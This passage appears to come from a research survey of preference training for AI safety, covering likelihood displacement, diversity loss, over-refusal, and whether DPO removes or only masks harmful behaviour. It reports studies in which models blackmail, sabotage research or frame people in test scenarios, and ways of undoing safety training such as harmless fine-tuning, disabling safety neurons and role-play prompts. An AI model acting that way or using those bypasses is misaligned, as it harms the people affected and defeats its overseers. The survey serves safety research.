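For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well as the tokens. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position in a response. With H_c for the chosen response's total and H_r for the rejected one's, their similarity score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. The score is high when the summed hidden embeddings of the rejected response point in a similar direction to those of the chosen one, so that lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. In the theory, every pair of positions has its own coefficient, but the score simplifies this by setting them all to 1. In the paper's tests, over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

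The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted general preference pairs by the score, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking and trained on each group separately. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

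Long rejected responses tend to have high scores because they contribute more positive terms, so Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length before filtering the safety data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Most of these pairs should contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, since pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher. Training on the filtered data raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates began to fall again.

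The filtered data, five per cent of some 370 pairs, is only about 18 pairs, less than one full training batch. So part of the protection may come from training less, and Razin and colleagues did not compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size. But less training can't explain why refusals rose above their starting level. A separate test also supports the filter's logic. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the data.

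#### Falling probability and safety

Filtering made the models refuse more often, but the chosen refusals still became less likely. The table shows the average change in their log-probability.

| Training data and loss | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| All pairs, DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Filtered pairs, DPO | −45.7 | −27.7 |
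| Human-labelled pairs, DPO | +54.6 | +24.9 |

The fine-tuning term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and it prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering increased refusals more, even though the chosen wording lost probability, so most of that probability must have gone to other refusals. Developers therefore have to look at what a model writes to know whether training has made it safer, because the log-probability of one refusal can move in the opposite direction.

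The human-labelled pairs came from various other models, and each contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Training on them caused no displacement, although the learning rate was also five times lower. This fits the earlier finding that labelled responses from elsewhere can be better negatives than unlabelled ones from the model itself. In safety training, a response that the model would write is useful as a negative only if it is harmful and the chosen response isn't.

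Other researchers change the loss instead of the data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a regularisation term that limits these drops. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of drift from the reference model. It proves that a measure can prevent displacement only if it is lowest where the trained model makes a response at least as likely as the reference model does. This condition may not be sufficient, and the proof concerns the best possible policy, which real training may not reach.

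Filtering out pairs of similar responses can also discard useful information. This filter, like Kumar and colleagues', would probably remove pairs that compare a useful answer with an evasive one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs but trains on them differently from easy ones. On general preference data, this approach outperformed two methods that add a term to protect the chosen response, but the tests did not involve refusals of harmful requests.

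### A possible source of evasiveness

These mechanisms suggest another explanation for why DPO made Kim and Lee's model evasive. Their curve for the chosen responses fell to about −2.0 under DPO, which is probably likelihood displacement. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so many pairs may have been similar. At least one response was also sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which produces more unlikely tokens for training to penalise.

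The lost probability could plausibly go to a phrase such as "I don't know". The phrase has only a few tokens, each easy to predict from the one before, so it can be among the most likely complete replies even if the model usually says something longer. The starting model already gave many evasive replies on the adversarial test, and squeezing would make them more common even if no evasive response was ever preferred in a comparison.

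On this account, penalising the unsafe response in Adversarial DPO should shift even more probability to the replies that are already most likely, because the unsafe response may be very unlikely without the control token. Yet Adversarial DPO added much less evasiveness than DPO did. The low weight that its loss can give each prompt would explain this, because a weak penalty on an unlikely response shifts little probability.

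## Whether responses stay diverse

Kim and Lee inferred diversity from low evasiveness, so their experiment does not show how much the replies differ in wording or content. A count of evasive replies can also miss needless refusals, because a model can refuse a harmless request directly.

### Four properties and how to measure them

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two still widely used measures of how much wording varies across responses to the same prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much each response shares word sequences with the others, so a high value means similar wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, so a high value means varied wording.

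An embedding model can be used to measure how much responses vary in content. It turns each response into a list of numbers, and responses with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between pairs of lists is close to zero if the responses all mean much the same.

The evasiveness rate is the share of responses that avoid a direct answer, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts, such as those in XSTest, that the model refuses. The reply "I won't explain how to kill a computer process, because killing is wrong" is a needless refusal, but it isn't evasive.

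The table applies these ideas to three invented models, each asked three times about the neighbour's barking dog. Different suggestions are counted by hand instead of with embeddings.

| Model | Answers | Distinct-2 | Suggestions | Evasive | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Have a friendly word with your neighbour." / "Go next door and explain the problem." / "Tell the owner how the barking affects you." | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
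| B | "You could talk to your neighbour." / "You could keep a log of the noise." / "You could ring the council." | 88% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | "I'm not sure I can help with that." / "Could you tell me more about it?" / "That sounds like a difficult situation." | 100% | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Model A is never evasive and never repeats a two-word sequence, but it gives the same advice every time. Model B gives more varied advice but scores lowest for wording, because all its answers begin with "You could".

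These scores all concern a single prompt. A model could always give the same answer to a given prompt and still give very different answers to different prompts.

Some safety papers use "diversity" in yet another sense. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steers a model away from harmful output during generation and reports that this doesn't reduce diversity. Its diversity score measures repeated word sequences within one response, so a model that gave the same fluent reply a hundred times would still score well.

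### How much preference training narrows responses

Researchers noticed a lack of diversity in responses soon after chatbots trained on human feedback appeared. Shypula and colleagues recount a 2023 report that the first ChatGPT couldn't produce varied jokes. In another early experiment, reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries more alike in wording and content than supervised fine-tuning did.

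*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity through each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The Think line learns to reason before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows changes in content diversity, measured by embedding distance, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity.

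| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in the Instruct line and 4 in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data used before DPO. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, so little variety was left for DPO to remove. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and regained some variety by training on broader data, but DPO then removed much of that variety. The DPO data also differed between the lines, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the earlier fine-tuning.

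Responses became less diverse in content, although their wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Like Model A's answers, its stories used different words for much the same material. A study that measured only distinct word sequences would have reported an improvement in diversity.

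The choice of loss can also affect diversity. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Content diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.41 after KTO, a method that learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad. Methods that label unsafe responses separately may therefore preserve more diversity than DPO, although this experiment did not test safety. KTO's advantage also disappeared when supervised fine-tuning used news articles, with every method scoring 0.30 or 0.31.

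### The role of the KL penalty

The formula for DPO's optimal policy shows how a moderate preference can become a near certainty. Suppose a share P of people prefer answer a to answer b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is log[P/(1 − P)], so the optimal policy satisfies

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the loss of variety in responses to the KL penalty, and gives the following calculation. Suppose 80% of people would rather hear "talk to your neighbour" than "keep a log", which is odds of 4 to 1, and the reference model assigns both the same probability. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the formula raises those odds to the tenth power, and the policy suggests talking to the neighbour 99.9999% of the time.

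Developers add the penalty partly to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives that collapse as the optimum for training without the penalty. The penalty prevents total collapse, but at the usual settings it is too weak to keep much of the minority's preference.

Simply raising β also ties the policy more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues point out that the KL penalty combines a reward for spread-out predictions with a penalty for text that the reference model finds unlikely. They give the first part its own weight, α, and keep β for the second. The optimal odds become

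π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)]^(β/α) × [P / (1 − P)]^(1/α)

The 80% preference stays at 80% when α = 1, but still becomes 99.9% when α = 0.2, twice the usual β. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between the usual setting and α = 1, because quality fell when α was too high. Their method produced more varied stories than DPO, which repeatedly produced a doctor named Amelia. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature also added variety, but the stories soon filled with nonsense words.

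Keeping every preference in proportion would be dangerous. If 20% of annotators preferred the answer recommending a sleeping tablet, a policy with α = 1 could recommend it one time in five. A developer wants the policy to be nearly certain when choosing between a safe and an unsafe answer, and much less certain when choosing between two good ones. A single β can't provide both, which is a reason to treat safety as a separate criterion. Adversarial DPO makes little use of this separation, since it pushes harder against the rejected response than against the unsafe one.

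However, the formula probably doesn't explain why Kim and Lee's DPO model became evasive. Their best DPO run used β = 0.9, and at that value the formula raises an 80% preference to only 82%.

Training can also stop far from the optimum. Olmo's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet content diversity rose by 4 points in one line and fell by 5 in the other. This may be partly because its reward depends on whether an answer is correct, so many different answers can receive the highest score.

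### Why good answers can disappear

Penalising bad answers doesn't have to make the good ones more alike. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a reward for correct answers. If training identifies every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before.

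Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.60. Training might raise the correct ones to 0.60 and 0.20. The first answer is still three times as likely as the second, although Gai and colleagues call its larger gain a bias towards likely answers.

The proportions change if the second correct answer never appears in the training samples. It then earns no reward, so training affects its probability as it would a wrong answer's. With the same settings, the two correct answers end at 0.72 and 0.04, making the first 18 times as likely as the second. Rare answers are the most likely to be missing from the samples, so this is a plausible cause of narrowing.

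The same reasoning applies if "correct" means safe. An ideal penalty would remove unsafe answers without changing the relative probabilities of the safe ones, as the optimal policy for SafeDPO does when all safe answers have the same reward. Training on a few responses per prompt can fall short of this because those responses leave out some safe answers and the squeezing effect favours answers that are already likely.

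### Counting only acceptable answers

When a model stops recommending sleeping tablets, most diversity scores will fall because it gives one fewer kind of answer, even if that answer was unsafe. Shypula and colleagues therefore measure diversity only among acceptable outputs. For stories, they multiply the quality scores of two responses by the difference between them. Two stories each with quality 0.5 and a difference of 0.8 score 0.20, while two each with quality 0.9 and a difference of 0.5 score about 0.41.

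The tests used 100 story prompts and 108 open-ended programming tasks. Models trained on preferences often scored lower than their predecessors on ordinary measures of diversity but higher on this measure. On the programming tasks, preference-trained models wrote less varied working programs than other models did, but so many more of their programs worked that their overall score rose.

The narrowing can still be harmful. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones. When they counted only correct responses, 83% of the fall in diversity remained in a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained in a set of programming problems. A similar calculation for safety would count only safe responses, so that removing harmful ones wouldn't count as a loss of diversity.

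### Evidence on rejecting bad responses

Hard Preference Sampling is a method that claims to reject harmful responses and still preserve variety. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, object that ordinary ranking losses teach a model to prefer a mildly harmful response to a worse one. Their loss instead ranks the best response above all the others:

loss = −log[exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(r_n))]

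Here r₁ is DPO's implicit reward for the best response, and r₂ to r_n are its rewards for the others. To save computation, the method samples one of the other responses at each step, with probability proportional to exp(γ × score). The score comes from a separate reward model, and γ rises from −5 to 5 during training.

By the end, the method therefore concentrates on rejecting the responses closest in quality to the best one. Suppose "talk to your neighbour" is the best answer, "keep a log" scores 0.9 and the sleeping tablet scores 0.2. At γ = 5, the method picks "keep a log" as the response to reject about 33 times as often as the tablet. This may improve the model's judgement, but it also discourages a good alternative.

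In an appendix to the *HPS* paper, Zou and colleagues suggest that, for prompts with several good answers, a second loss could be added that treats the second-best response as preferred too. They write that this "maintains response diversity", but they didn't test it. In their formula, the first loss still includes the second-best response among those to reject, so the two losses partly conflict.

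Their main experiments don't measure variety either. They report reward scores, win rates, margins between responses, and BLEU, which here measures how closely an answer matches one preferred answer. A model could score high on BLEU even if its responses had become less varied.

In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare positive and negative examples on questions with no single right answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese medical questions, sampling four answers to each. Answers at or above the average reward of the four counted as positive and the others as negative. Training on positive answers alone quickly lowered the entropy of the model's predictions and shortened its answers. Training on only the negative answers kept entropy higher and made answers longer, in line with the results from mathematics.

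Zeng and colleagues conclude that negative examples increase diversity, but only their entropy results support this. They also cite higher Rouge-L scores, but Rouge-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a model could score highly by repeating the reference every time.

The best-of-eight results give a rough check on diversity, because extra attempts help more when answers differ. The table compares the Rouge-L score of one answer with the best score of eight on a set of urology questions.

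| Training | One answer | Best of eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive answers only | 0.293 | 0.327 | 0.034 |
| Negative answers only | 0.327 | 0.361 | 0.034 |
| Both, with GRPO | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.032 |
| Both, positive answers at one tenth weight | 0.322 | 0.366 | 0.044 |

Extra attempts helped the two one-sided methods equally. Training on negative examples produced answers closer to the reference, but there is no sign that they differed more from each other. The largest gain came from combining strong penalties with weak rewards. A negative answer in this experiment is only below average, so it may still be safe and medically sound.

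No study found so far measures response diversity in preference optimisation both with and without unsafe negatives. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) comes fairly close. It applies DPO to helpfulness and harmlessness data and plots toxicity against variety of content, but it compares ordinary DPO with a version in which the model first generates keywords for its answer, and both versions use the same unsafe examples. *UniDetox* (2025) measures toxicity and distinct word sequences over 25 continuations of each prompt, but for a different kind of training.

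Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether responses stay diverse. They could train two models on the same chosen and rejected responses, add unsafe responses as negative examples for one of them, and then sample many answers from each. They should compare models that are about equally safe, since heavier training may reduce both harm and variety.

### When a uniform refusal is acceptable

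A developer may want no variety in whether the model complies with a harmful request. Suppose someone asks how to poison a neighbour's dog. A model that refuses 99% of the time gives more varied answers than one that always refuses, but a user who asks it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

A model can refuse consistently and still give different replies, since a message about self-harm needs a different answer from a question about poisoning a dog. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* argues that common safety data reinforce terse refusals unlike the model's natural writing. Its method favours safe responses that are also informative, so that safe behaviour doesn't depend on a few unusual phrases.

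The loss of variety matters more when it spreads to ordinary requests, as evasiveness did in Kim and Lee's DPO model. An average diversity score over all prompts can hide this, because the score also falls when responses to harmful requests become more consistent, which is welcome. Researchers need to report diversity separately for harmful and harmless requests.

### Restoring variety with separate pairs

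Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, restore variety by building preference pairs for that purpose alone. Their method, ReDiPO, takes missing answers from the base model, the version that has had only pre-training. It has five steps:

1. For each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts, the base model and the finished assistant each write 16 responses.
2. The assistant rewrites the base model's responses in its own style, keeping their subject.
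3. An AI judge removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those of much lower quality than the assistant's average.
4. Each remaining response gets a diversity score of 1 minus its similarity to the most similar other response.
5. The method pairs responses of similar quality, marks the more unusual one as chosen, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in diversity.

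Ordinary DPO then trains the assistant on these pairs. If nearly all its answers about the dog suggest talking to the neighbour, a pair might have "keep a log" as the preferred response and another suggestion to talk to the neighbour as the rejected one. Both responses are safe, and the second is rejected only because it is redundant.

Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with DPO on pairs chosen for quality. They also tested DivPO, the method from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), which selects unusual responses as winners from those the model already gives. In the table, "variety" is the average number of genuinely different answers among repeated samples, and "attacks" is the attack success rate on direct harmful requests.

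| Training | Qwen3-4B: variety | Attacks | OLMo-3-7B: variety | Attacks | Llama-3.1-8B: variety | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.78 | 41.3% | 8.17 | 55.4% | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| Assistant | 2.56 | 4.2% | 5.57 | 10.4% | 5.16 | 22.5% |
| DPO | 2.56 | 6.3% | 5.17 | 9.2% | 3.67 | 36.7% |
| DivPO | 2.57 | 5.0% | 5.23 | 9.2% | 4.97 | 25.0% |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 2.9% | 7.43 | 8.3% | 7.42 | 19.2% |

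ReDiPO recovered more than half of the lost variety in answers on all three models. Attack success didn't rise noticeably; it fell slightly on each model, but by less than the margin of error. Less variety doesn't necessarily make a model safer, since plain DPO reduced both variety and safety on Llama.

The gains came with a drop in Llama's accuracy at following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 68.4%, although plain DPO lowered it further, to 64.5%. The rewriting step also loses some of the base model's ideas. In a check of 30 samples per model, only 70% of Qwen's rewritten answers kept the original subject at least partly.

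Increasing variety without such filters can bring back harmful answers. Another method, DDPO, gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is unusual. On Qwen, with a different set of prompts, DDPO produced more variety than ReDiPO (6.83 against 5.88), but its attack success rate was 29.6%, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO.

ReDiPO discards unsafe responses before building pairs, so a developer could use it alongside a method that penalises them. Samuel and colleagues didn't try this combination. None of their five benchmarks measures over-refusal, so a model trained this way might give more varied responses and still refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a monster in a video game.

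## Whether harmful behaviour is removed or only suppressed

After preference training, a model may stop recommending a sleeping tablet for the neighbour's dog. It may have lost the ability to give that answer, or it may have kept the ability but stopped using it on prompts like those in training. An ordinary safety test can't distinguish the two cases. The difference shows when a prompt is unlike the training data or when someone changes the model afterwards.

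### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, that produce toxic text. As a model reads, each layer adds something to the hidden embedding h, the model's numerical summary of the text. Much of this comes from units called neurons. Each neuron has two fixed lists of numbers, k and v, and adds

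f(k · h) × v

to the hidden embedding. The first factor is the neuron's activation, where f is a function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. So k determines which text switches the neuron on, and v determines what the neuron then adds.

To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden embeddings. They picked the 128 neurons whose v aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting the v of one of them from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score of GPT-2's output from 0.453 to 0.305, on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text.

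They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was a toxic continuation produced by steering GPT-2 with the classifier. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Each parameter, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before training (1 means the same direction). Small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted h, which lowered k · h for the toxic neurons, so they activated less.

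Suppose a toxic neuron has k = (1, 2) and the hidden embedding is (3, 1), so k · h is 5. If DPO shifts the embedding to (2.5, −1), k · h drops to 0.5 and the neuron adds very little, although its k and v are unchanged. Multiplying k by 10 would bring k · h back to 5.

Lee and colleagues tried this on seven toxic neurons in the trained model, and toxicity returned to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic parts of the model rather than removing them. The experiment shows that those parts still work, but it is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by avoiding them. The same change might make any version of GPT-2 more toxic, and they don't report trying it on the original model.

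Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that second claim on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works by reducing these activations, this change alone should lower toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

| Model | Original | Toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | DPO |
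|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models. The rest comes from tiny shifts throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons push the hidden embedding less towards toxicity than before, and the others push it more towards toxicity.

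A neuron can help reduce toxicity by activating less if its value vector points towards toxicity, or more if it points away. Yang and colleagues also split neurons by whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO levels lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

That result is partly built into the method, since the four groups contain every neuron whose push towards toxicity fell and none whose push rose. Yang and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by only 1%, in the direction their account predicts and without using the DPO-trained model. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, with some loss of text quality.

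The later study supports the earlier finding that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place, but it finds that bypassing them explains little of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back, but they didn't measure how easily this happens. A change involving hundreds of thousands of neurons might even be harder to reverse by altering seven of them.

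Both groups suspect that the KL penalty keeps the changes shallow. If they are right, a developer who wants a deeper change may have to accept more damage to the model's ordinary language.

Toxicity in these studies mostly means crude or insulting wording. The results may not carry over to dangerous advice that contains no offensive words, such as the advice to give a dog a sleeping tablet. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which looks at safety training more broadly, found that switching off neurons critical for reasoning left safety behaviour largely unaffected. This suggests that models learn to refuse without working out why a request is harmful.

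Later training may also suppress refusals without removing the model's recognition of harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) points to evidence that a model can go back to giving harmful answers while its internal state still represents the request as harmful.

### Harms missing from the negative examples

If a penalty only masks the responses it was applied to, it should do little to reduce other kinds of harm. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested this on three chat models from the Qwen and Llama families. They used DPO to train separate versions on pairs of safe and unsafe responses about cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity, then tested each version on all three subjects and on general safety. The test prompts discouraged refusals.

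Safety transferred between subjects. DPO transferred better overall than three methods that steer a model's activations during generation, and it did especially well at improving general safety after training on one subject.

One possible reason is that the model learns to refuse more. In the main experiment, which used 5,406 pairs covering many harms, the smallest Qwen model's over-refusal rate rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. But Llama's fell from 10.8% to 8.8%, while its attack success rate dropped to zero or nearly zero, so Llama must have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. Guan and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the versions trained on a single subject, where it matters most whether the model is just refusing more.

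In all three subjects, the user also openly asks for something harmful. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) instead tests models on images and questions where the danger lies in an unstated consequence. DPO on one safety collection raised an older model's score for noticing risks from 0.09 to 0.30, but a second collection with almost twice as many pairs raised it only to 0.19. Some more advanced models lost part of their ability to reason about such situations. Learning to reject openly harmful answers evidently helps only to a limited extent when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

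How the unsafe responses are generated also matters. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) compares several methods, some of which produced models that were very safe on prompts like those in training but much less safe on others. Preference training can also leave a model's answers unchanged even on prompts from the training data, as one DPO run in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* did. Two other attempts also failed to stop that model from complying with harmful requests.

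#### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow improvement in much larger models at Anthropic. The test places a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time.

The first remedy was to train on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaves well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the original test only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's answers also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

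Another data set worked better. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice without facing any temptation itself. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of the lookalike situations, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a wider assessment. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential, since the rate on the original test was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

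Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on good answers, so they don't test a penalty on unsafe responses, but they do show how misleading a test can be when it resembles the training data. Kim and Lee's low toxicity figures may be misleading for the same reason, since their toxic dialogues and adversarial prompts share a source. A penalty also marks the answer about the dog as one to avoid without giving a reason, so the model has to infer whether the problem is the tablet, the dog or the word "crush".

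How a model generalises from its training data may depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a developer's statement of how its model should behave. Two models that then had identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which statement the documents discussed. Models with different earlier training might likewise generalise differently from the same set of unsafe responses.

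Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular attack. If a developer only wants to stop a chatbot from using slurs, a penalty on examples of slurs may not need to generalise far.

### Whether safety survives harmless fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished model to a new task by training it on harmless data, which can undo its safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a study from November 2026, attributes this to stock refusals. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary prompts appeared in only about 1% of responses.

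The study trained a model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful prompt. The model learned it within roughly 100 steps, about as quickly as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The first gradient at the output layer was eight times as large for the fixed refusal as for safe replies written for each request. The study suggests that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite, partly because it has little connection to the prompt.

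The study's DPO experiment used 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and three models with little or no earlier safety training. One version of each model learned from the dataset's own pairs, which contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. The other learned from pairs selected from 50 of the model's own responses, with a preference for safe answers that were also informative. All the models were then trained further on harmless Alpaca instructions. The table shows how often they gave harmful responses to AdvBench requests.

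| Model | Source of pairs | After DPO | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Collection | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| Mistral | Model's own | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca | Collection | 66.3% | 86.8% |
| Alpaca | Model's own | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | Collection | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna | Model's own | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Mistral went from almost never giving a harmful response to giving one three quarters of the time. Models trained on their own responses ended up slightly safer in every case, which the study counts as better retention. But the Alpaca and Vicuna models trained this way ended up safer because they had a lower harmful rate to begin with, and that rate rose more than it did with the collection's pairs.

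The evidence that natural wording helps is stronger for supervised training. After further training on mathematics problems, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for a model that had learned fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for one that had learned replies suited to each request. The chosen response may therefore strongly affect how long safety lasts. The DPO experiment changed both the chosen and rejected responses, so it can't show whether a better choice of unsafe response would help too.

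#### A comparison with models that had no DPO

The table above doesn't show what harmless fine-tuning does to a model that never had the DPO training. Guan and colleagues tested this by giving the original models and the DPO-trained ones the same further training on 20,000 harmless examples. The figures below show the share of responses that were harmful, averaged over three models.

| Test prompts | Original: before | Original: after | DPO: before | DPO: after |
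|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 2.8% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Prompts that discourage refusal | 28.8% | 39.4% | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| Role-play prompts | 41.1% | 73.5% | 2.7% | 43.6% |

Most of the safety advantage from DPO survived harmless fine-tuning, even though the DPO models became far less safe than they had been just after training. On role-play prompts, their rate of unsafe responses rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. The original models also became much less safe, so DPO's advantage over them fell from 38 percentage points to 30. On prompts that discourage refusal, the advantage fell only from 27 points to 25.

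The averages don't show how much the results varied. On role-play prompts, the Llama model's rate after fine-tuning was 2.9%. The larger Qwen model's rate was 86.9%, compared with 96.2% for its original version, so DPO made little practical difference there.

After fine-tuning, the models Guan and colleagues used still gave few harmful responses to plain requests, compared with 71% to 75% for Mistral. This is most likely because their chat models already had safety training, whereas the Mistral model had learned its safe behaviour almost entirely from the DPO it had just undergone. The studies also used different judges and training settings.

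### Safety that depends on a few neurons

The other November study, by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, is about direct tampering with the model. Earlier research had found that disabling a few per cent of a chat model's neurons can remove most of its safety behaviour while leaving its other abilities nearly intact. Anyone who can download a model's weights can do this.

Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the finding that DPO reduces toxicity through small shifts in every neuron, because the two results concern different behaviour. Yang and colleagues studied how base models come to swear less, while the research on safety neurons examined how chat models recognise a harmful request and refuse it. A few neurons could be necessary for recognising the request even if the response involves the whole network.

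Dashtbani and Dmitrienko identify the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. They then train the model with DPO on 1,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, along with harmless examples. During training, they gradually switch off more of these neurons, so the model has to learn to behave safely without them. At the end, the researchers switch all the neurons back on.

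To test Gemma-2-2B, they located the safety neurons again in the finished model and disabled them. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more harmful responses.

| Training | Score under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| DPO alone | 0.52 |
| DPO with random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| DPO with all safety neurons switched off from the start | 0.38 |
| DPO with safety neurons switched off gradually | 0.23 |

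Adding more preference pairs with unsafe responses helped somewhat, but the model still depended heavily on a small set of neurons. The same pairs were far more effective when the model couldn't use those neurons during training. W-DOOR, Zhao and colleagues' token-weighted method, scored 0.62, which is worse than DPO alone, although the two methods also used different data.

Gemma's average attack success rate also fell from 41.6% to 13.2% on ten kinds of reworded harmful request, although training had included no such requests. Over-refusal rose only from 2% to 4% on 100 harmless prompts.

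The method gives the model more ways to suppress harmful knowledge, so disabling one is no longer enough, but it doesn't remove that knowledge. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and they don't test whether the extra protection survives harmless fine-tuning.

### Suppression or removal

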